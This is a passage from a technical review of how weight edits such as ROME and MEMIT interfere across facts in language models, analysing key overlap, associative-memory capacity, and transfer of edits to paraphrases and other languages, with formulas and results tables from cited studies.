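and this is again the minimum for any change that fits all the new pairs exactly. If the new keys are orthogonal in whitened space, G is diagonal and the total is the sum of the costs of the separate edits. Overlap between the new keys can raise or lower it. For two keys with equal leverage h and a whitened cosine of c, the total is

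$$\frac{|\delta_1+\delta_2|^2}{2h(1+c)} + \frac{|\delta_1-\delta_2|^2}{2h(1-c)}$$

The second term can make the interference large. It vanishes if both keys need the same change, and as c approaches 1 the two edits together then cause no more interference than one. If the changes have equal length but are at right angles, the total is $2|\delta|^2/h(1-c^2)$. At c = 0.99, that is about 50 times the interference for orthogonal keys. To return different values for nearly the same key, the matrix has to amplify the small difference between them, and it amplifies that difference just as much when it appears in other keys. At c = 1 an exact solution exists only if the two changes are identical.

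Gupta and colleagues ran into the numerical side of this. They found that G often has eigenvalues of very different sizes, which makes its inverse unstable, and so they add 0.1 to each entry on its diagonal. This has a consequence that follows from a standard matrix identity:

$$(G + \lambda I)^{-1}K_e^TC^{-1} = K_e^T(\lambda C + K_eK_e^T)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the corresponding part of MEMIT's formula. The stabilised version of EMMET is therefore a least-squares edit with a λ of 0.1, relative to the scale of C, and no longer meets its constraints exactly. This makes it less surprising that EMMET and MEMIT performed very similarly in batches of up to 10,000 edits.

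A least-squares edit escapes the enormous cost of conflicting targets by missing them. Suppose q new facts have exactly the same key. MEMIT's formula then moves the value for this key by

$$\frac{q\,h}{\lambda + q\,h}\;\bar\delta$$

in which $\bar\delta$ is the average of the q requested changes and h is the leverage with respect to the C in MEMIT's formula. If 100 requested changes have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their average is only a tenth as long, and it matches none of them well.

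In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) tested this case with 100 invented facts about one subject, John Smith, and with the same relations and answers attached to 100 different subjects. Efficacy for John Smith dropped sharply with two facts in a batch and fell below 50 per cent at ten. The table shows their results in per cent for all 100 facts at once.

| Model | Efficacy, different subjects | Efficacy, John Smith | Locality, different subjects | Locality, John Smith |
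|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 30 | 90 | 100 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 93 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 38 | 82 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99 | 31 | 91 | 100 |

Locality is near-perfect for John Smith because the edit fails and, as Dong and colleagues also infer, barely changes the model. Fine-tuning, which trains the weights directly instead of solving for keys and values, did about equally well on both sets. This supports the explanation that shared keys cause the failure, over the possibility that facts about one person are harder to insert.

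The problem also occurs when keys are close but not identical. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, efficacy was lowest in batches with an average distance of 0 between keys, higher at 10 and higher still at 25. These are raw distances, so they correspond only loosely to the cosine in the formula. MEMIT-Merge addresses the problem by searching for a single value that serves all facts about a subject. This raised efficacy for John Smith to between 51 and 71 per cent in the same test, with locality of at least 98 per cent. One vector apparently could not encode all 100 facts, even without conflicting targets.

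### When outputs move but answers do not

These bounds all measure how far a layer's output moves, not how many answers change. In theories of associative memory, these two measures can differ greatly.

These theories usually take the answer to be whichever candidate on a fixed list has the highest inner product with the output. Interference then matters only if a wrong candidate scores higher than the right one. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, illustrate how this can happen with three stored pairs. With invented numbers, suppose the first key has an inner product of 0.6 with each of the other two keys. The vectors for the first two answers are orthogonal, while the third answer's vector has an inner product of −0.1 with the first and 0.8 with the second. When queried with the first key, a memory that simply adds up the three pairs gives the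 right answer a score of 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the second answer a higher score of 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08. Without the third pair, the right answer would score 1 and the second answer 0.6.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that such a sum, stored as a d × d matrix, can hold many more than d pairs when the key and answer vectors point in random directions. Each of the other n pairs adds about 1/d to a wrong answer's score, with a random sign, so together they add about √n/d. The right answer scores about 1. The memory therefore works for up to about d² pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas requiring orthogonal keys would limit it to d.

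Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, determined the logarithmic factor. For every right answer to beat all its competitors, d² has to exceed

$$2\,n\log n$$

Above this threshold some matrix recalls all n pairs with high probability, and below it none does. The logarithm comes from the competition: the largest of n random scores is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ times their typical size, and the right answer has to beat the largest. For d = 1,600, the size of the hidden state in GPT-2 XL, the threshold corresponds to about 110,000 pairs. The simple sum provably works if d² exceeds 8 n log n, or up to about 31,000 pairs. (Both figures apply a result about very large d to a finite size, so they are rough.)

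At 31,000 pairs, the output of the simple sum is the correct value plus an error more than four times as long. The memory still gives the right answer every time, although it would look useless if measured by squared error. This is because the error is spread over 1,600 dimensions, and only a small part of it points towards any one wrong answer. A typical interference coefficient of 0.01 is minor in comparison, unless δ is very long or the answer was nearly tied before the edit.

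A matrix can store more pairs if the right answer only has to rank near the top. By Barnfield and colleagues' formula, a matrix with d = 1,600 could store about 316,000 pairs with almost every right answer in the top 1 per cent of candidates. Later layers would still have to select from about 3,000 candidates.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, arrived at the same threshold through a simplified model in which each key has its own set of competitors. They add that the threshold stays the same if keys use some directions much more than others, provided they are Gaussian and use every direction, because the matrix can undo the uneven scaling. They also note that the best matrix raises each correct score just above the level of its strongest competitors. This saves capacity, but it suggests that a memory filled close to its limit has little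 margin, so even a small shift from an edit could change answers.

How well the theory fits facts in a language model depends on two assumptions. The first is that the vectors are random, but related subjects may have similar keys and similar values. The second is that every key has its own answer, but many people share an answer, such as French for their mother tongue. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity may fall to about d when many keys share answers, and Cabannes and colleagues' model, in which keys do share answers, stores at most about d associations. However, the value stored for a person covers all the facts about that person, and few people have all of them in common.

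## How much keys overlap in real models

The limited number of dimensions explains interference coefficients of about 0.01, but Hu and colleagues found some close to 1. The implications for editing depend on which facts and layers these large values come from.

### Measurements in eleven models

Hu and colleagues randomly chose 128 CounterFact facts from those that all eleven of their models complete correctly. In every layer, they read each fact's key at the last subject token. They estimated C from a 2022 copy of Wikipedia and computed p for every ordered pair of facts, which gave one 128 × 128 matrix per layer. The models were GPT-2 (Small, Medium and Large), the research models Pythia (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion), GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

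If editing one fact never affected another, every entry off the diagonal would be zero. Hu and colleagues found non-zero entries in every layer, but this is a weak result on its own, because even two random directions are almost never exactly orthogonal. The distribution of the entries is more informative, with a sharp peak at zero and much heavier tails than a normal distribution. Most pairs of facts therefore hardly interfere, while a few interfere strongly.

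Hu and colleagues compare models by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher when a few values lie very far from the mean. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with model size, and within a model it fell from early to late layers. They take high kurtosis as a sign of weak superposition, and conclude that larger models store facts in more nearly orthogonal directions and that directions overlap more in later layers because those layers represent sparse, semantic features.

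### Why the strongest pairs have similar endings

For four of the models, Hu and colleagues list the 20 largest coefficients in the first layer, which they number 0. In GPT-J the first 14 are all 1.00. They belong to seven pairs, each in both directions:

- "University of Washington" and itself, since two of the 128 facts are about it
- "Kingdom of Afghanistan" and "Afghanistan"
- "Independent State of Croatia" and "Croatia"
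- "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky"
- "Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov" and "Nikolay Nekrasov"
- "Pierre Trabaud" and "Patrick Rambaud"
- "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1"

The fifteenth value is only 0.13. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats these pairs alike because the facts are closely related, and that the sudden drop shows a larger model making finer distinctions.

A simpler explanation is GPT-J's architecture. In each layer, the attention module and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, so the first layer's MLP receives nothing from earlier tokens. Its input is only the current token's embedding, which is a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary and doesn't encode position, because GPT-J takes word order into account only inside the attention modules. The key in this layer therefore depends only on the token itself. Two names that end in the same token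 have the same key, and the coefficient between them is exactly 1. The names in each of the seven pairs end in the same letters or digits.

In GPT-2, attention comes before the MLP and the input also contains the token's position, so the keys of two such names differ slightly. The coefficients between Mayakovsky and Bukovsky range from 0.87 to 0.98 across its three sizes. GPT-J uses the same token vocabulary as GPT-2, which would explain why Hu and colleagues saw strong entries at the same places in the matrices of different models. They took the matching positions as a sign that the facts are related.

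The values just below the drop fit this explanation too. GPT-J has a coefficient of 0.13 from "Windows 2000" to "Honda S2000", and one of 0.12 from "Final Fantasy X" to "Honda CBX". The second pair is a video game and a motorcycle whose names end in the same letter.

Hu and colleagues write that if an edit gave Mayakovsky French as his native language, the model would also answer French for Bukovsky. This is plausible for an edit in GPT-J's first layer, but such an edit would equally affect every other text with the same final token. Editing methods don't use that layer. MEMIT's edits to GPT-J start at layer 3, and by then attention has brought information from the earlier parts of the name into the last token. Hu and colleagues give heatmaps and density curves for the edited layers but no values for individual pairs, so it is unknown how much the keys for Mayakovsky and Bukovsky still overlap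 there.

### Whether larger models have less overlap

Kurtosis is a poor measure of how much keys overlap, because multiplying every coefficient by ten makes all interference ten times as large but leaves kurtosis unchanged.

Kurtosis also rises and then falls as strong overlaps become more common. Suppose the 16,256 off-diagonal entries follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their kurtosis is 3, but it rises to about 2,500 if one pair of facts has a coefficient of 1 in both directions. With seven such pairs, as in GPT-J, it is about 930, and with 35 it is about 220.

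The decline in later layers could therefore mean either that strong overlaps become more common there, as Hu and colleagues believe, or that they become rarer because attention has separated names that share only an ending.

They also found lower kurtosis in Llama-2 than in the much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, which they attribute to Llama-2's architecture. Its vocabulary could also explain the difference. Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits, so "Windows 2000", "Honda S2000" and "Nokia N70" all end in the same token, which could produce many more strong pairs.

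Keys in larger models also have more dimensions, which complicates the comparison because typical coefficients shrink as one over the square root of the number of dimensions, even if the model organises its facts no better. The table compares this estimate with the values that Hu and colleagues list for the first layer. The last column, which is not in their paper, calculates total interference by adding up the squares of the 20 largest coefficients.

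| Model | Dimensions of a key | Typical coefficient for random directions | 20th-largest coefficient | Sum of squares of the 20 largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.61 | 13.9 |
| GPT2-Medium | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.53 | 13.8 |
| GPT2-Large | 5,120 | 0.014 | 0.35 | 13.5 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 0.008 | 0.07 | 14.1 |

These numbers give some support to the scaling claim. From GPT2-Small to GPT2-Large, the 20th-largest coefficient falls by 43 per cent, while the increase in dimensions would account for a fall of only 23 per cent. Moderate overlaps therefore seem to become rarer as models grow. GPT-J's much lower value is harder to interpret because its first layer works differently.

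The strongest overlaps, however, do not weaken. The sum of squares is nearly the same in all four models. In GPT-J, the 14 coefficients of 1.00 alone raise the root mean square of the whole matrix to 0.029, almost four times the value for random directions. Names with the same ending cause this excess, and more dimensions would not remove it.

The sample is also small for a distribution in which rare pairs matter most. Hu and colleagues tested sample sizes from 16 to 128 and found that the shape of the distribution had stabilised before 128. But the overall shape is a poor guide to how often a subject has a near neighbour. If a subject had ten close neighbours among the 20,390 others in CounterFact, a random sample of 127 would include any of the ten only about 6 per cent of the time. The facts are also unusually easy, because they were limited to ones that even GPT2-Small completed correctly.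 In several, the subject contains the answer, as in "Honda S2000 is developed by Honda".

### Subject keys at the edited layers

Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between raw keys in layers that editors change, using 200 samples from S2RKE, a benchmark for editing several facts about one subject. The average of 0.04 between different subjects, mentioned earlier, comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where they edit layers 4 to 8. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the average was about 0.11. The average was also near zero in layers 7 to 11 of the 7B Qwen model and in layers 15 and 17 of Qwen2.5-14B. They conclude that the keys of different subjects are naturally orthogonal, and argue from this that C can be left out.

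In *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?*, Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025) measured the angles between activation vectors in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama2-7B and similarly found "relatively high orthogonality".

An average cosine of 0.11 is much larger than random directions would give. A key in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 dimensions, so the cosine of two random directions is typically 0.008 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average over many pairs would be almost zero. For a large set of keys scaled to length one, the average cosine between pairs equals the squared length of the mean key. An average of 0.11 therefore means that the mean key has a length of about 0.33 and that the keys of all subjects share a sizeable component.

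The shared component matters if an editor replaces C with the identity matrix, as Liu and colleagues propose. An exact edit then moves the output for another subject by the raw cosine times δ, provided the keys are equally long. In Llama-3.1 this would be about a tenth of δ on average, compared with a typical hundredth for an edit that uses C.

However, their own locality scores hardly changed. In Llama-3.1, locality was 65.3 per cent before editing, 65.2 with MEMIT-Merge, which uses C, and 64.8 with their editor RoSE, which does not. A tenth of δ may be too little to change many answers. RoSE also searches for the new values differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of C.

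Liu and colleagues also found that keys for closely related subjects, such as "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16", can be far from orthogonal, with a raw cosine as high as about 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. They edited the model to say that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16 and then asked who released the iPhone 11. The model answered Tesla, Musk's company, after the MEMIT-Merge edit and Musk himself after the RoSE edit.

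Unlike Hu and colleagues' strongest pairs, these two names end in different digits, so a shared final token cannot explain their overlap. The overlap must come from the earlier part of the names or from what the model associates with both phones. The failure of MEMIT-Merge also suggests that C does not separate the two keys well enough, although this one example does not show how common such pairs are.

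Even at the edited layer of a single model, whether keys are nearly orthogonal depends on which tokens they come from. *AnyEdit++* compared keys from successive pieces of one long answer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neighbouring pieces often had highly similar keys when the answer was cut into fixed lengths. The keys were closer to orthogonal when the cuts fell at words to which the model had assigned low probability.

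### What the keys of all names have in common

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, examined the shared component directly. They collected the keys of 10,000 entities from ParaRel, a dataset of facts from Wikidata, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that contain most of the keys' squared length. They call the strongest of these directions entity-agnostic, on the assumption that they represent general properties such as being a proper noun. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they took enough directions to cover 40 per cent of the total squared length. They chose 40 per cent because it gave good editing results, so it does not measure how much names share.

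They then tested whether these directions behave the same way in other data. Among 5,000 entities from CounterFact, the shared part of the key had a variance of 2.04 and the remaining part 5.27. Among 5,000 entities from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the variances were 1.33 and 5.94. As they expected, the shared part varies less between entities, but it is far from constant.

These figures allow a rough check of Liu and colleagues' average. If the shared directions also contain 40 per cent of the squared length in the new data, and the remaining part averages out to zero, then the mean key accounts for 17 per cent of the squared length in CounterFact and 27 per cent in zsRE. Random pairs of names would then have average cosines of about 0.17 and 0.27. These are somewhat above the 0.11 in Llama-3.1, but they support the idea that the average is positive because names have something in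 common.

Park and colleagues also measured how much of an edit's effect comes through the shared part of the keys. They made 1,000 edits to Llama-3 in batches of 100, then multiplied the weight change in the first edited layer by whole keys and, separately, by only the shared part of each key. The table gives the squared length of the second result as a percentage of the squared length of the first. AlphaEdit is a variant of MEMIT designed to confine its changes to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses.

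| Prompts | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 28 | 46 |
| Paraphrases of it | 29 | 47 |
| Neighbouring subjects | 68 | 81 |

(These percentages are not exact shares, because the shifts from the two parts of a key can partly cancel or reinforce each other.)

Most of the interference with neighbouring subjects in this layer thus seems to come from what names in general have in common. C should keep edits away from directions that are common in the corpus as a whole, but it gives little protection to rarer directions, which can include ones that are common among names.

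The finding also means that the peak at zero in Hu and colleagues' distributions does not rule out a small overlap shared by all names. If names share a direction that remains after whitening, their coefficients should be slightly positive on average, but an average of 0.01 or 0.02 would hardly be visible in a density curve that extends to 1.

### Raw and whitened angles

Hu and colleagues found that in the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, but the angles between raw keys did not. They conclude that superposition occurs in whitened space and not in the space of raw activations.

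The cluster at 90 degrees is mostly a result of whitening. Suppose each key is a shared vector plus a random vector whose squared length is one ninth as large. Any two raw keys then have a cosine of about 0.9. C is an uncentred average, so it includes the shared vector, and whitening shrinks that vector until it is no stronger than any other direction. In 14,336 dimensions, the typical cosine after whitening is about 0.008. The angles would therefore cluster around 90 degrees even if the model did nothing to separate its keys. Only the tails, where some pairs overlap much more than this, are evidence of how the model represents facts.

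The results for raw keys are easier to reconcile, because they come from different layers:

| Study | Model | Layers | Keys | Result for different subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | eleven models | all | whitened | most coefficients near zero, a few close to 1 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | last | raw | no tendency towards 90 degrees |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | edited layer | raw | average cosine 0.11 |
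| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 to 11 | raw | average cosine near zero |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 15 and 17 | raw | average cosine near zero |

The two papers that disagree both use Llama-3.1-8B, one in its base version and the other in its instruction-tuned version. The model has 32 layers, and editors change layers 4 to 8. Raw keys can be almost orthogonal in those layers and still resemble each other in the last layer, where the model prepares its next-token prediction. This may be because the likely next words after the name of a person or a product are often the same ("is", "was" or a comma), but neither paper tests this.

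Another possible influence on raw cosines is the type of MLP. GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia compute keys with a single matrix and a function σ that suppresses negative entries. Llama and Qwen models have gated MLPs, which multiply two vectors entry by entry:

$$k = \sigma(W_{gate}\,x)\odot(W_{up}\,x)$$

As *MuEdit* (2026) notes, the second weight matrix maps this product to the output just as before, so the editing formulas still apply. But gating changes the angles between keys. In an ungated MLP, most large entries are positive, so two unrelated keys tend to have a positive inner product. If the inputs to σ were independent and standard normal, unrelated keys in GPT-2 would have an average cosine of about 0.19. In a gated MLP, the second factor can have either sign. If it averages zero and is independent of the first factor, the average cosine between unrelated keys is zero.

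This calculation fits the low values in Qwen2.5, but gating cannot be the whole explanation. Llama-3 is gated, yet its last layer shows no tendency toward orthogonality. Gupta and colleagues also found fairly orthogonal vectors in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, which have no gates. To isolate the effect of gating, one could train two models that differ only in gating and compare their keys at the same layer.

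For editing, the most useful comparison would be between whitened keys at the edited layers, because whenever the formula includes C, the interference coefficient depends on them. Liu and colleagues expect these keys to be nearly orthogonal as well, because they take unrelated concepts to be statistically independent. That is a reasonable guess for random pairs of subjects, but the argument doesn't cover related ones, such as Léon Blum and Danielle Darrieux, who were both French, or two models of the same phone.

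### Similar hidden states among thousands of facts

A much larger survey, *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026), suggests that related facts are often close together. It compared 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects, using the hidden state at the last subject token instead of the key, taken from the deepest layer that causal tracing links to factual recall. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, or 11 per cent of the collection. Three facts about Audrey Hepburn had almost as many close neighbours. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88 per cent of its links connected facts about different subjects.

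These numbers are consistent with an average key cosine near zero. The MLP turns hidden states into keys, and two similar states can produce less similar keys. The hidden states may also share a large component that raises all their cosines. But the numbers do show that a single fact may have hundreds of near neighbours, which a sample of 128 facts can miss.

Baser and colleagues then tested whether this similarity predicts the side effects of edits. For each of three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B-Instruct), they chose 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited control fact. They made the edits with five methods, including ROME and MEMIT, and measured how much the model's output for the control fact changed. The rank correlation between this change and the cosine was between 0.70 and 0.92. The similarity of the two facts' gradients, which takes more compute to measure, had a rank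 correlation of between 0.31 and 0.69 with the change.

The correlation is probably lower for ordinary pairs of facts, because Baser and colleagues chose their pairs to cover a wide range of side effects, which makes any correlation stronger than it would be among random pairs. Their results for Llama-3 are also inconsistent. The main comparison gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the movement of the output scores, but a second analysis by layer, which according to the paper uses the same pairs, gives only 0.62 to 0.71. They describe their evidence as correlational. They also compared the cosine only with gradient similarity, so it is still unknown whether the interference coefficient at the edited layer would predict side effects better.

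## Which other prompts an edit reaches

The interference coefficient p(e,j) gives the share of an edit that reaches another key. Suppose an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. A coefficient near 1 makes the edit general if the other key comes from a differently worded prompt about her, but if that key belongs to Léon Blum, the edit changes his mother tongue too. An edit can be both general and local only if the keys for different wordings of one fact are closer together than the keys for different facts.

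### Other wordings of the same fact

Rewording a prompt changes the key only if it changes the text before the subject's name. A GPT-type model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Darrieux" depends only on the name and what comes before it. "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" and "Danielle Darrieux grew up speaking" therefore give the same key, and the same share of the edit reaches both. The answers can still differ, because later layers combine the subject's value with the words that follow. The question "What is the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux?" gives a different key because other words precede the name.

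*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this change in GPT-J, using 500 cases from MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that require combining two or more facts. It compared the subject's raw key in the editing prompt with its key in a rephrased prompt. The average cosine similarity between the two keys fell steadily from about 0.80 in layer 5 to about 0.50 in layer 25.

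They also applied ROME to one layer at a time. The table shows the percentage of questions about the edited fact that the model then answered correctly. The edited fact was the first step of a two-step question in 240 cases and the second step in 359. The last two columns come from 100 CounterFact edits.

| Edited layer | Correct answers, first-step facts | Correct answers, second-step facts | CounterFact generality | CounterFact locality |
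|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 72.1 | 98.5 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 52.6 | 92.5 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 28.1 | 73.0 | 65.6 |

He and colleagues suggest that the drifting keys partly explain the decline. That is plausible, but the correct answers fall much faster than the cosine, which should still be near 0.58 at layer 20 if it declines steadily. Depth itself may also matter, because GPT-J has 28 layers, and after layer 20 few remain in which attention can carry the subject's value to the end of the prompt. ROME can make up for this on the prompt used for the edit, because it searches for a value that works there (efficacy at layer 20 was still 94 per cent), but that value may not work on other prompts. The cosines also compare raw keys, while ROME's coefficient depends on the whitened keys.

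Locality also gets worse with depth, and layer 5 has the best locality and generality of these four layers.

A stronger edit has more effect on paraphrases, but also on neighbouring subjects. In Redundant Editing, He and colleagues ran ROME separately on several layers and put all the edited matrices into one model, so that the fact would be available both early and late enough for two-step questions. Each matrix delivers the whole change by itself, so six of them may deliver up to about six times the change. Suppose the coefficient in every layer is 0.3 for a paraphrase and 0.05 for a neighbouring subject. One edited layer moves their values by 0.3δ and 0.05δ, and six similar ones move them by 1.8δ and 0.3δ.

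With six edited layers, the model correctly answered 97.5 per cent of the questions about first-step facts and 91.6 per cent of those about second-step facts. Its average accuracy on the two-step questions was 31.6 per cent, compared with 16.1 per cent when only layer 5 was edited. But locality on CounterFact fell from 76.3 to 17.0 per cent, and the model's text became very repetitive.

### The same fact in other languages

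Translation changes the key far more than rephrasing does. Verma and colleagues computed the interference coefficient, including C, from a subject's English key to its key in four other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the coefficient for German peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer, and Chinese fell in between.

They relate this ranking to how much the languages differ in structure, such as word order. Spelling could also explain it. German is the only one of the four that shares a script with English, and many names have the same final token in both languages. The two explanations are hard to separate with these languages.

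The effect on answers is clearest in the other model, Gemma-3-4B. An English ROME edit raised the log ratio of the new answer's probability to the old answer's by 2.58 in English, 0.64 in German and 0.25 in Hindi, but by at most 0.04 in Urdu and Chinese. This is roughly the order of the coefficients, except that Chinese should come before Hindi.

It is harder to draw conclusions from the Llama results. Efficacy on CounterFact was only 50.8 per cent in English, the language of the edit, and 72.6 per cent in German. An edit that fails about half the time in English can't be the main reason for the higher score in German. Efficacy measures only which of two answers is more probable, so the German score may partly reflect which answer was already more probable before the edit.

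Verma and colleagues then tested the effect of moving the keys closer together. They trained layers 16 to 25 of Llama so that a subject's vectors in different languages became more similar, and repeated the English edits at layer 20.

| Language | Coefficient before training | Coefficient after | Efficacy before, per cent | Efficacy after, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 | 72.6 | 61.2 |
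| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 | 46.7 | 59.2 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 | 33.6 | 39.5 |

After the training, much more of the edit reached the other languages, but only Urdu and Chinese improved noticeably, and German got worse. The training also lowered scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Their explanation is that each language needs a different change in value. They split the change that a native edit would make, $\delta_2$, into a part along the English change $\delta_1$ and a part at right angles to it:

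$$\delta_2 = \gamma\,\delta_1 + \delta_2^{\perp}, \qquad \frac{|\delta_2 - p\,\delta_1|^2}{|\delta_1|^2} = (\gamma - p)^2 + \frac{|\delta_2^{\perp}|^2}{|\delta_1|^2}$$

The left side of the second equation is the squared gap between what the native edit would deliver and what the English edit delivers. An English edit cannot supply the part at right angles, which was about 0.9 times as long as $\delta_1$ in all four languages. Picking the best layer for each fact reduced this ratio only to about 0.8. Statistical models trained to predict the missing part from the English change explained less than 4 per cent of the variance in $\delta_2$.

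A large gap need not mean that the edit fails, even though the algebra is right. Many different vectors can make the same answer likely, and gradient descent may find a different one for each prompt. In a test on 21 facts, the part at right angles was already 0.72 times as long as $\delta_1$ for an English paraphrase, and 0.83 times as long for both German and an English sentence that stated the fact in reverse ("Y is the capital of X").

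The training experiment gives similar evidence. When its averages are put into the equation, the gap grows for Hindi (from about 0.92 to 1.02), Urdu (0.90 to 0.99) and Chinese (0.99 to 1.00), where efficacy rose, and shrinks slightly for German, where efficacy fell. This calculation is rough because squaring an average doesn't give the average of the squares. But across facts, too, the gap correlated only weakly with how much worse the English edit did than a native one (rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.22).

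Overlap is therefore necessary for transfer at the edited key, because the edit changes nothing there if the coefficient is zero. Even with overlap, the change may still not produce the right answer.

### Predicting which unrelated facts will change

Any overlap between an edited fact and facts about other subjects is unwelcome. Baser and colleagues designed CLARE, the hidden-state cosine from their survey of facts, to identify which facts overlap before an edit is made. It needs only a partial run of the unedited model for each fact.

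The strong rank correlations with side effects reported earlier cover two measures. They range from 0.80 to 0.92 for how far all the model's output scores moved, and from 0.70 to 0.85 for the change in the log-probability of the control fact's original answer. The score therefore predicts general disturbance somewhat better than it predicts damage to the answer itself.

In plots of one edited fact against many controls, Baser and colleagues saw little change below a score of about 0.7 and a steep rise above it. They suggest that 45 degrees may be a geometric boundary, beyond which two facts share part of the same representation. The editing formula contains no such boundary, because the shift is proportional to the interference coefficient. A simpler possibility is that the bend comes from how the model converts hidden states into keys. Most pairs of facts score between 0.2 and 0.6, so a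 moderate score may reflect only what all subjects have in common. The keys may overlap strongly only for pairs that score well above that range.

A high score does not guarantee damage. Baser and colleagues list six counterexamples whose side effects they consider minimal. One is convincing, because changing Denmark's capital to London in GPT-2 XL changed the log-probability of Stockholm as the capital of Sweden by only 0.07, despite a score of 0.88. The others are less convincing. After an edit that made English the official language of Germany, the log-probability of "Polish" for Poland changed by 1.43. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability changed by a factor of about four, and in a third case by a factor of about eight.

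The score also leaves out things that affect interference. It is symmetric, while p(i,j) and p(j,i) can differ, and it doesn't depend on whether the editor uses C. Two wordings of one fact would also score high, so the score can't be used to tell wanted overlap from unwanted overlap. Baser and colleagues propose using it to select facts that an editor should protect, but they did not build such an editor.

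### Several facts about one subject

Keys overlap most between facts about the same subject, which share nearly the same key. An edit to one of these facts therefore applies almost in full to the others, and only the content of the value can limit the change to the intended fact.

This separation is imperfect even after one edit. Suppose ROME edits the model to say that the tallest building in the world is the Eiffel Tower. The question "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" contains the edited subject, so the edit affects it, but the answer should be France. A study by He and colleagues found that the model often answered with the edited fact instead, in this case the Eiffel Tower. After edits to layer 5, this error blocked 30 per cent of the two-step answers the model would otherwise have got right, compared with 3 per cent in the unedited model.

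In a batch edit, facts about the same subject interfere with each other, as Dong and colleagues showed with John Smith. Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, gives these facts a single merged value and works well as long as the wording of the prompt stays the same. On the S2RKE benchmark, Liu and colleagues measured its efficacy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 99.2 per cent with the original kind of prompt, a statement to complete, and at 75.5 per cent when they asked for the same facts through instructions and questions.

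In one example, an edit changed the location of Imo State from Nigeria to Merthyr Tydfil, Wales. Asked directly where Imo State was, the model answered Poland. The same batch of edits had set the state's latitude to 48 and its longitude to 17, which is near Bratislava, so the answer may mix several edited facts, though it is hard to tell from a single case.

### The "covariance trap"

Liu and colleagues attribute this failure partly to the merged value and partly to C. They measured the new value's tolerance, which is the length of the longest random noise vector they could add to it while the model still reliably gave the new answer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the tolerance averaged 92.9 for single facts but only 23.3 for merged ones. They attribute the drop to the search for the merged value, in which each fact pulls in a nearly unrelated direction.

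The second length is the deviation D. With $k_o$ as the key in the editing prompt, $\tilde k$ as the key in another wording and Δ as the weight change, it is

$$D = |\Delta\,(\tilde k - k_o)|$$

This is the difference between what the edit adds to the output in the two wordings. The average given earlier is above the tolerance with $C$ (26.1) and below it with the identity matrix (17.4). The paper attributes the larger value to a "covariance trap", in which $C^{-1}$ magnifies small differences between wordings.

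Their proof does not establish this. Let d stand for $\tilde k - k_o$. The least-squares formula gives

$$D = |R\,K_1^T(C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}d|$$

where $K_1$ contains the edited keys and R the requested changes, as before. The appendix assumes that $K_1^TC^{-1}d$ is about zero, on the grounds that a difference in wording has nothing to do with the subject. With this assumption, $(C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}d$ reduces to $C^{-1}d$, which can indeed be large. But the factor $K_1^T$ still stands in front of it, and $K_1^TC^{-1}d$ is exactly the quantity that the appendix has just set to zero. Under its own assumption, the deviation would vanish. The measured 26.1 is real, and it shows that the assumption is wrong.

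The interference coefficient offers a simpler reading. For one edited key and an exact edit,

$$D = |1 - p(o,\tilde k)|\,|\delta|$$

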